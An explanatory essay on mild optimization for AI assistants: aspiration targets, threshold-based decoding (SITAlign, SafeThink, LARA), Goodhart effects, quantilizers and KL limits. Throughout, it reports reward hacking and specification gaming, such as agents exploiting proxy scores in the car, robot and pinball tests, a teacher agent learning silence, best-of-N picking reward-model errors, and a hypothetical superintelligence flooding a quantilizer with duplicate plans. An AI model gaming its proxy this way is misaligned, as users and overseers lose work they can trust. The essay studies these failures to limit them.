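Aiming for a target takes more accurate knowledge than maximizing does. Suppose two actions would bring in 20 and 10, but an agent that is still learning estimates them at 8 and 4. A maximizing agent still picks the right action, because the estimates are in the right order. An agent with a target of 10 picks the same action, because 8 is the estimate closest to its target, and gets 20 instead of the 10 it was aiming for.

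The learning agents made this kind of mistake. Early in training they underestimated how much reward they could get, so they began each attempt by maximizing and far exceeded their targets. Later they learned to compensate by avoiding rewards towards the end of an attempt, which brought the average closer to the target. A simpler rule that subtracted each reward from the remaining target was more stable, because an agent that had collected too much could stop collecting. But this rule can leave an agent with a target it can no longer reach. For example, an agent aiming for 10 that receives 15 on its first step would need −5 from the rest of the task.

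Dima and colleagues are more optimistic about learning, and report that preliminary experiments with a single measure suggest it is workable. But an assistant that learns from experience could behave like a maximizer while its estimates are still poor, when its designers have the least reason to trust it.

### Thresholds in text generation

SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, guides a language model's answers to maximize a main objective while keeping others above thresholds. It adjusts the probability of each next word, or part of a word, as the model writes, without changing the model itself.

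For each possible next word, SITAlign estimates the reward that the finished answer would receive on each objective. Let *Q*<sub>1</sub> be this estimate for the main objective, such as helpfulness, and *Q*<sub>i</sub> the estimates for the others, such as harmlessness. The method looks for the probabilities π that maximize

E[*Q*<sub>1</sub>] − *β* *D*(π, π<sub>0</sub>), subject to E[*Q*<sub>i</sub>] ≥ *t*<sub>i</sub> for every other objective.

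*D* measures how much the new probabilities differ from the original model's probabilities π<sub>0</sub>, *β* sets the weight given to that difference, and *t*<sub>i</sub> is the threshold for objective *i*.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to choose either of two words, *β* is 1 and the harmlessness threshold is −12.

| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Expected helpfulness | 2 | 1 |
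| Expected harmlessness | −20 | −8 |
| Probability without the threshold | 73% | 27% |
| Probability with the threshold | 33% | 67% |

Without the threshold, the average harmlessness would be about −17. To raise it to −12, the method adds harmlessness to helpfulness with a weight of about 0.14. This makes the second word twice as likely as the first. If the average had already been above −12, the weight would have been zero and the threshold would have had no effect. Calculating the exact weights for every word would take too long, so SITAlign approximates them.

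Like the agent at the market, this model meets its threshold only on average. If it samples words with these probabilities, a third of its answers still start out heading for −20. A threshold on the average is better suited to qualities such as humour than to safety, because a dull sentence does little harm.

To test whether a threshold could be enough, the researchers had a language model write 20 answers to each test prompt. A reward model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. This supports the idea that pushing the score much higher brings little benefit, but up to one in ten of the answers above the threshold may be harmful.

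In their main tests, the researchers compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives. GPT-4 judged each method's answers against a baseline model's, and the researchers counted how often those answers won or tied. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than the other method's when the threshold was on harmlessness, and about 10% higher when it was on humour. As one would expect, the other method did better on the objectives that SITAlign only kept above a threshold.

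The harmlessness threshold in these tests was −12, which gave a 50% win-tie rate on that objective. When the researchers raised it, harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell. The results support stopping at a harmlessness threshold if it is set at the right level.

The researchers based the thresholds on a reward model's scores and GPT-4's judgments, not on individual users' choices, though they suggest that human feedback could refine them. Because GPT-4 also judged the final answers, the tests would miss any kind of harm that GPT-4 consistently overlooks. A threshold of −12 on this reward model's scores is a useful estimate of what GPT-4 would accept, but it is little evidence of what a particular user would accept.

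SITAlign also still maximizes one reward, so errors in that reward can distort its answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect proxy score too strongly while generating answers inevitably lowers their true quality. It proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding how strongly to optimize before this happens. SITAlign limits this danger by penalizing departures from the original model, but its designers leave open whether the thresholds on the other rewards also help.

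### Later methods

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason in writing before they answer. Its method, SafeThink, scores each step of the reasoning for safety and leaves the step alone if it meets a threshold. Otherwise, SafeThink rejects the step and adds a short reminder to think safely before the model tries again.

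SafeThink's formal goal differs from SITAlign's in two useful ways. First, it requires a minimum *probability* that the next step meets the safety threshold, while SITAlign requires only a high enough average. In the example with two words, requiring a 90% chance of meeting −12 would allow the first word at most 10% of the time instead of 33%. Second, the goal is to find the reminder that changes the model's behaviour least among those that work well enough, not to maximize a main reward. In practice, the researchers chose a single reminder in advance and used it throughout.

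SafeThink reduced the share of successful attacks by 30 to 60% across six models and four sets of prompts designed to get around safety training. For one model, the share fell from 63.33% to 5.74%. Accuracy on a set of math problems hardly changed, from 65.20% to 65.00%. Reminders in the first one to three steps were usually enough. As with SITAlign, GPT-4 judged about 90% of the answers above the threshold to be safe.

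The experiments also show that searching for an acceptable option fails when the model rarely generates one. Under attack and without the reminder, the models almost never produced a safe next step, so even the best of 20 attempts stayed below the threshold. If only one attempt in a thousand is acceptable, 20 attempts have a 2% chance of finding one. With the reminder, as few as two attempts were enough. An assistant that can't find an acceptable option may therefore do better to change how it generates options than to keep generating them the same way.

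Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give a model a budget for expected harm. Their method, LARA, scores each answer as

*r* − *λc*,

where *r* is its helpfulness, *c* is its harmfulness and *λ* is the price of harm. If *λ* is 1, an answer with a helpfulness of 5 and a harmfulness of 2 scores 3, so it loses to a harmless answer with a helpfulness of 4. LARA uses a small set of prompts to find the price that keeps the average harm within the budget. This is fairly easy, because a higher price never increases the average harm. The program can therefore try a price, see whether the harm is too high or too low, and narrow the range.

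The calculation applies to complete answers, so it fits best-of-*N* sampling, with the adjusted score in place of the usual reward. Chittepu and colleagues say that when the method guides a model word by word, the calculated value is a heuristic that doesn't exactly enforce the budget. Among the methods they tested that leave the model unchanged, best-of-*N* performed best.

The budget covers average harm over all prompts, so a user can't tell from it alone how bad the worst answer might be. If harmless answers score 0, a model that scores 10 on one answer in a hundred and 0 on the rest has the same average as one that scores 0.1 on every answer. The penalty for harm may also be wrong if users ask for different things from those in the calibration prompts, as the researchers acknowledge.

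*ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) gives users more control and is designed for emotionally difficult or high-stakes conversations, in which a flat refusal can leave a distressed person without help. It is meant to rule out harmful answers before improving the remaining ones on five qualities, including empathy and truthfulness. It compares the original model with a copy trained on harmful answers, then shifts the original in the opposite direction. This makes harmful answers less likely, but it doesn't check each answer against a limit.

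Users can state how much each of the five qualities matters to them, with weights that add up to 1, but these weights aren't aspiration levels. Someone who gives truthfulness a weight of 0.6 and empathy 0.4 hasn't said how truthful an answer must be to be good enough. The model could still trade away some truthfulness for enough empathy, which a minimum level of truthfulness would prevent.

| Method | What it maximizes | What it limits | Who sets the limit |
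|---|---|---|---|
| SITAlign | One main reward | The average of each other reward | Developers, using a reward model and GPT-4 |
| SafeThink | No main reward | The safety of each reasoning step | Developers, using a safety model |
| LARA | Helpfulness | Average harm | Developers, as a harm budget |
| ProSocialAlign | A weighted mix of five qualities | Harm, without a numerical threshold | Developers, though users set the weights |

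Personal thresholds are possible in principle. SITAlign's designers expect acceptable thresholds to vary widely between people and tasks, and a developer can change a threshold without retraining the model. But a user can't be expected to know whether they would accept a score of −12. An assistant could show them a few answers that score between −16 and −8 on a quality that is up to them, such as formality, ask which are acceptable, and set the threshold from their replies. To stop at good enough on the main objective too, it could use the method Rho and Lee used for best-of-*N* sampling, and stop writing new answers once one passed every threshold.

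## Quantilizers and other forms of mild optimization

An option can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the score is wrong, and the harder an assistant searches for high scores, the more wrong ones it finds. A quantilizer limits the harm from these errors, even if nobody knows which scores are wrong, by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions.

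### How searching selects errors

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens when people optimize a metric. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the problem with a probably apocryphal story about a nail factory. The factory made tiny, useless nails when its quota was for the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when its quota was for their weight.

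A search can go wrong even if nobody is gaming the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares best-of-*N* sampling to an auction, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Suppose a flat's score is its true value plus an error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, a flat that scores 4 points above the mean is then only 2 points better than the mean, and the other 2 points are error. Searching harder still finds better flats, but on average only half of the gain in score is a gain in true value.

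Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose the flats' true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every score is exact except for one flat in 1,000, whose score is 10 too high. The table shows what happens when an assistant takes the first flat that scores above a threshold.

| Threshold | Flats examined, on average | Share of picks that are mistakes | True value, on average |
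|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 42 | 4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 426 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 969 | 97% | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 4, the assistant examines almost a thousand flats and does little better than picking one at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If errors are independent of true value and extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of a random option. If extreme errors are rare enough and true values have no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues note that their model could describe a satisficing agent that chooses at random among acceptable actions. Stopping at a threshold therefore isn't safe in itself, because a very high threshold can favor errors as much as maximizing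 does.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted source of ordinary actions, such as those people take, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* (the top 10% if *q* = 0.1), keeping their relative probabilities.

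Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. Actions below the cutoff get zero, and an action that straddles it gets whatever probability is left. For every action, therefore,

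*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now suppose each action has a cost *c*(*a*) that the proxy score leaves out and that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The expected harm that the score doesn't measure is at most 1/*q* times its value under the base distribution. For example, if ordinary actions lead to disaster once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 leads to disaster at most once in 10,000 times. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action scores in the top 10%. If disasters are unrelated to the score, the rate stays at one in 100,000.

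Although a quantilizer picks at random, no other rule with the same limit on each action's probability gets a higher expected proxy score. The quantilizer gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, and so on until no probability is left. A rule that exceeded the limit for even one action would lose the guarantee, because all of the hidden harm might come from that action.

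MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, says that quantilizing can also address the worry that a satisficing agent might build a maximizing one. If people in the base distribution hand a task to a maximizing agent one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does so at most one time in 100,000, however well that plan scores.

### Stopping at a threshold as quantilizing

MIRI calls quantilization a formalization of satisficing. If an assistant draws options at random from the base distribution, the two are exactly the same. Suppose it takes the first option whose score reaches a threshold *t*, and let *q* be the chance that a random draw passes. To pick option *a* on its *k*th draw, the assistant must draw *k* − 1 options that fail and then draw *a*. For any option that passes, the total probability is

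*D*(*a*) [1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + …] = *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Options that fail have a probability of zero. This is a quantilizer whose *q* is the chance that an ordinary option passes the threshold.

In the flat search, one flat in five scores at least 80, so an assistant with that threshold makes no flat more than five times as likely to be chosen as a random pick would. With a threshold of 98, the limit is 50 times. The assistant examines 1/*q* flats on average, and 1/*q* is also the largest factor by which hidden harms can grow.

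Picking the best of *n* random draws has a similar limit. The assistant can pick option *a* only if it is among the draws, and the chance of that is at most *nD*(*a*). The limit applies to any rule that picks one of *n* draws, so a designer can enforce it by capping the number of draws, whatever the user's standard. But a threshold can achieve the same expected score with a lower limit. A threshold of 96 matches the expected score of the best of 50 flats, but multiplies a flat's chance of being picked by at most 25, instead of up to 50.

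The bound explains the earlier example, in which one listing in 50 was a fraud that outscored every real flat. With a threshold of 80, all the frauds and a fifth of the real flats pass, so *q* is 21.6%, the factor is about 4.6, and the risk of picking a fraud rises from 2% to about 9%. If the user sets an unrealistic aspiration level by insisting on something that no real flat offers, only frauds pass, so the factor is 50 and the assistant is certain to pick a fraud if it keeps looking.

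*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also uses a threshold to define a quantilizing agent. The agent tries every state it can reach, randomly picks one whose observed reward passed the threshold, and stays there. In one example, a robot gets inflated rewards only in the shower. If many other places offer high rewards, the robot will probably end up in one where the reward is real.

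### How large a fraction to use

Taylor's bound doesn't show which *q* to choose. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, helps by separating an action's true value into the proxy score and a part that the designer left out. Suppose the omitted part never makes an action better than its score, and lowers the value of ordinary actions by at most *k* on average. A quantilizer then guarantees an average true value of at least

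(average proxy score) − *k*/*q*.

In the flat search, the chosen flat scores 100 − 50*q* on average. Suppose one flat in 50 has a hidden defect as bad for the user as losing 100 points, so *k* is 2.

| Threshold | Expected score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 50 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
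| 98 | 99 | 100 | −1 |

The best guarantee comes from a threshold of 80. In general, the best threshold is 100 − √(200*k*), which is the reservation-value formula with the hidden cost *k* in place of the search cost *c*. The two formulas match because an assistant with a threshold makes 1/*q* looks on average and pays *c* for each, while the hidden cost can also grow by a factor of 1/*q*. If both apply, the threshold is

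100 − √(200(*c* + *k*)).

This changes how much an assistant should raise its threshold when searching becomes easy. If scores are perfect, reducing *c* from 2 to 0.02 raises the best threshold from 80 to 98. If *k* is 2, the same reduction raises it only from about 72 to 80, because making the search almost effortless doesn't make the assistant's scores more accurate.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the defective flats have top scores. If defects are equally common at every score, the hidden cost stays at 2 whatever the threshold, and the assistant can safely search for longer. A developer could estimate *k* by having people inspect a random sample of ordinary flats. That is easier than finding every way a score can go wrong, but a small sample can miss rare disasters.

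### When quantilizing is appropriate

Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee only if the part of an action's value that the proxy omits has an upper limit. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have hidden effects worth 1,000 points of good, and the other half 1,000 points of harm. These effects average zero, so the base distribution looks safe. But if the harmful actions have slightly higher proxy scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chooses only those. MIRI likewise reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

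If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from maximizing the score or from copying the base distribution. If neither is limited, only copying gives any guarantee. How useful quantilizers are therefore depends on the task. An assistant choosing between ordinary flats is unlikely to miss a huge hidden benefit, but an agent that can act freely in the world could do both good and harm that its designers didn't foresee.

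Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy score that an agent could exploit. In the first, a car had to drive out of a valley to a finish line, but its score measured how far right it was. An agent trained to maximize the score stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned points for leaning forward, so it leaned over and fell. In the third, an agent playing video pinball trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring.

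Carey built the quantilizers by training neural networks to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations. There were 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizing agents in all three environments. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and pinball.

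These results fit the theory poorly. Only pinball met the condition for the guarantee, yet quantilizing worked best with the robot. The networks copied the demonstrations imperfectly, and the guarantee doesn't cover copying errors. The experiments show that a quantilizer can avoid crude exploits, but not that it is usually worth using instead of simple imitation.

### Where the bound fails

The link between thresholds and quantilizers holds only if the assistant draws its options from the base distribution, as when it reads listings at random. An assistant that invents a negotiating strategy and keeps revising it to raise its score may arrive at one that has zero probability under that distribution. Carey proves that the loss is then unbounded. Stopping the revisions once the strategy scores 80 doesn't restore the bound.

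A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* asked whether a superintelligence could defeat a quantilizer by generating thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous action. It could if the quantilizer gave every option equal weight. Suppose there are 1,000 plans and the highest-scoring one is dangerous. If the agent adds 9,000 copies of it with tiny changes, the whole top 10% is dangerous. A true quantilizer avoids this because the copies must share the original's probability of 1 in 1,000. But an assistant that samples listings from a website has no such protection against a fraudster who posts the same fake flat a hundred times.

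The base distribution may also be unsafe. If a website shows paid listings first, an assistant that reads them in order samples from what advertisers chose to promote rather than from the whole market. A model that imitates people can also be unsafe, even if the people are trustworthy. Suppose they would never sign a lease without reading it, but a model trained to imitate them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could then sign an unread lease as often as 1 time in 100.

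Even if a quantilizer limits the added risk at each step, the risk can multiply over a long task. Suppose a disaster requires six unusual steps in a row, and an ordinary person takes each one time in ten, so they cause the disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of actions at every step could take all six with certainty if those steps score in the top tenth. Each step would then be ten times as likely, and the disaster a million times as likely.

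The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, which keeps the factor at ten. But this leaves little room for improvement at each step. If a plan has 20 independent steps, choosing from the top 10% of plans is about as selective as dropping the worst 11% of options at every step, since 0.89²⁰ is about 0.1. For problems with finitely many situations and actions, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for quantilizing over a sequence of decisions, and the computation isn't fundamentally harder than for ordinary optimization.

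### Limits on departure from a reference model

The usual penalty for departing from a language model's earlier behaviour is based on a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the earlier version, called the reference model. It is the average of

ln(*P*(*a*)/*D*(*a*))

over the answers the new model gives. Here *P*(*a*) is an answer's probability under the new model and *D*(*a*) its probability under the reference model. For a quantilizer, this comes to ln(1/*q*), because every action it takes has become 1/*q* times as likely. A threshold of 80 in the flat search therefore has a divergence of about 1.6, measured in units called nats.

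An average can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more likely. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million action could become under three limits, each just loose enough to allow the threshold of 80.

| Limit | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 1.6 nats | About 15% |
| Average factor *P*(*a*)/*D*(*a*) of at most 5 | About 0.2% |
| Factor of at most 5 for every action | 0.0005% |

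A KL limit therefore protects much less against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. Kwa and colleagues prove that if extreme rewards are common enough under the reference model, a new model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence by occasionally producing an extreme error. The new model can do this while being no more useful than the reference model.

Their tests suggest that the reward models they examined don't have this problem. The rewards mostly looked close to a bell curve, and a search for text with extreme scores found little to exploit. A model that used the best such text in 1% of its answers would have a divergence of about 13 nats but gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Kwa and colleagues caution that future reward models may differ.

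In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the reference model is an imperfect imitation of people. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. With a total budget of 20 nats for diverging from the reference model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5.

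| Budget | Agent's teaching judged better | Reference model's teaching judged better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20 nats | 11.3% | 88.7% |

The judge was another language model, GPT-3.5. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always behave in a way that the reference model would about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding with silence. They suggest that a good imitator can't rule out simple behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, and that an agent seeking reward can exploit this uncertainty.

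The total budget mattered more than the budget per word. When the researchers lengthened the conversation but kept the total the same, silence was at least as common. The agent used most of its budget to switch to silence and very little to stay silent. A limit on each step that looks strict may therefore still allow a lasting change in behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person would give it, and asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little to act on. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, an AI that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the person. But nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

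### Over-optimized reward models

Best-of-*N* sampling comes close to the flat search, because a language model draws its answers from a base distribution. It can make an answer at most *N* times as likely as it was under the model, but with *N* = 512 that limit still allows a lot of selection for errors.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on three sets of reasoning problems, using a reward model to pick among answers from the small language model Llama-3.2-3B. As the number of answers, *N*, grew, accuracy first rose and then fell. To counter this, the researchers trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward for large prediction errors, which suggest that an answer is unusual and its reward unreliable. The table gives the best accuracy at any *N* and then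 the accuracy at *N* = 512.

| Problems | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, picking the highest-reward answer out of 512 eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. Ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer worked much better, even though the second network was trained only on GSM8K problems. Current assistants are far stronger than this model, so the size of the drop may not carry over to them. But the results show that searching through more answers can greatly reduce accuracy when the reward model is unreliable.

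In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-*N* sampling can do well if *N* suits the problem, but gets worse once *N* is too large. They propose a method that penalizes the average factor from the earlier table, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as *N* grows. Yu and colleagues object that this method is too conservative in practice, because it also penalizes unusual answers that really are better.

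Huang and colleagues also show that no selection method can fully overcome a faulty score. Any method will, in some cases, fall short of an ideal policy by at least *ε*√*C*/4, where *ε* is the typical size of the score's errors on ordinary answers and *C* is the average factor by which the ideal policy would raise the probability of the answers it gives. With typical errors of 2 points and a factor of 50, the shortfall in those cases is at least 3.5 points.

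Developers may be able to find a good stopping point by experiment. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, for best-of-*N* sampling and several related methods, true quality has at most one peak or one low point as optimization increases. A developer with some reliable judgements of quality can therefore look for the peak without testing every setting.

The same researchers also tested a softer rule that picks among the *N* answers at random, favouring those with higher proxy rewards. In a simulation, they made the proxy misleading only for the 5% of answers it scored highest. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, the softer rule got roughly 10% more true reward than always picking the top-scoring answer. Tuning the rule's softness required access to the true reward, which an assistant doesn't have when it is guessing what a user would like.

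Limits on optimization also help during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that training without them usually brought only modest improvement. With a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from a reference model, the score of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 26.3% to 52.8%, while that of a 0.5-billion-parameter model rose from 12.8% to 16.9%. Gradient regularization, which steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model matter less, did better than the KL penalty when the reward model was weak.

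In all of these experiments, researchers set the limits to suit the reward model's errors. None tested whether stopping at what the user finds good enough would have prevented the decline.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who sets the limit | What it protects against | What it costs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | Nobody | Missing a better option | Long searches and more exposure to errors in the score | The highest proxy score among the options examined |
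| User's aspiration level | The user, directly or through the assistant's estimate | Searching for more than the user wants | Better options that the search never reaches | The quantilizer's bound, but only if the assistant draws options from a safe source |
| Aspiration-based agent | The user or designer, as a target range | Pushing a measured total to an extreme | A single result can miss the target | Expected totals stay in the range if the agent's model of the world is right |
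| Quantilizer | The designer, through *q* and the base distribution | Rare harm that the score leaves out | The highest-scoring actions, and most actions that people rarely take | Expected hidden cost at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's |

The quantilizer has the clearest protection against hidden harm, but that protection weakens as tasks get harder. If one ordinary attempt in five succeeds, a quantilizer can succeed every time while making harm at most 5 times as likely as in an ordinary attempt. If only one in a million succeeds, that factor rises to a million, and the bound becomes useless against a disaster that one ordinary attempt in 100,000 causes. The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But an assistant choosing among existing flats or a handful of drafts can put much of the idea into practice with a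 simple threshold.
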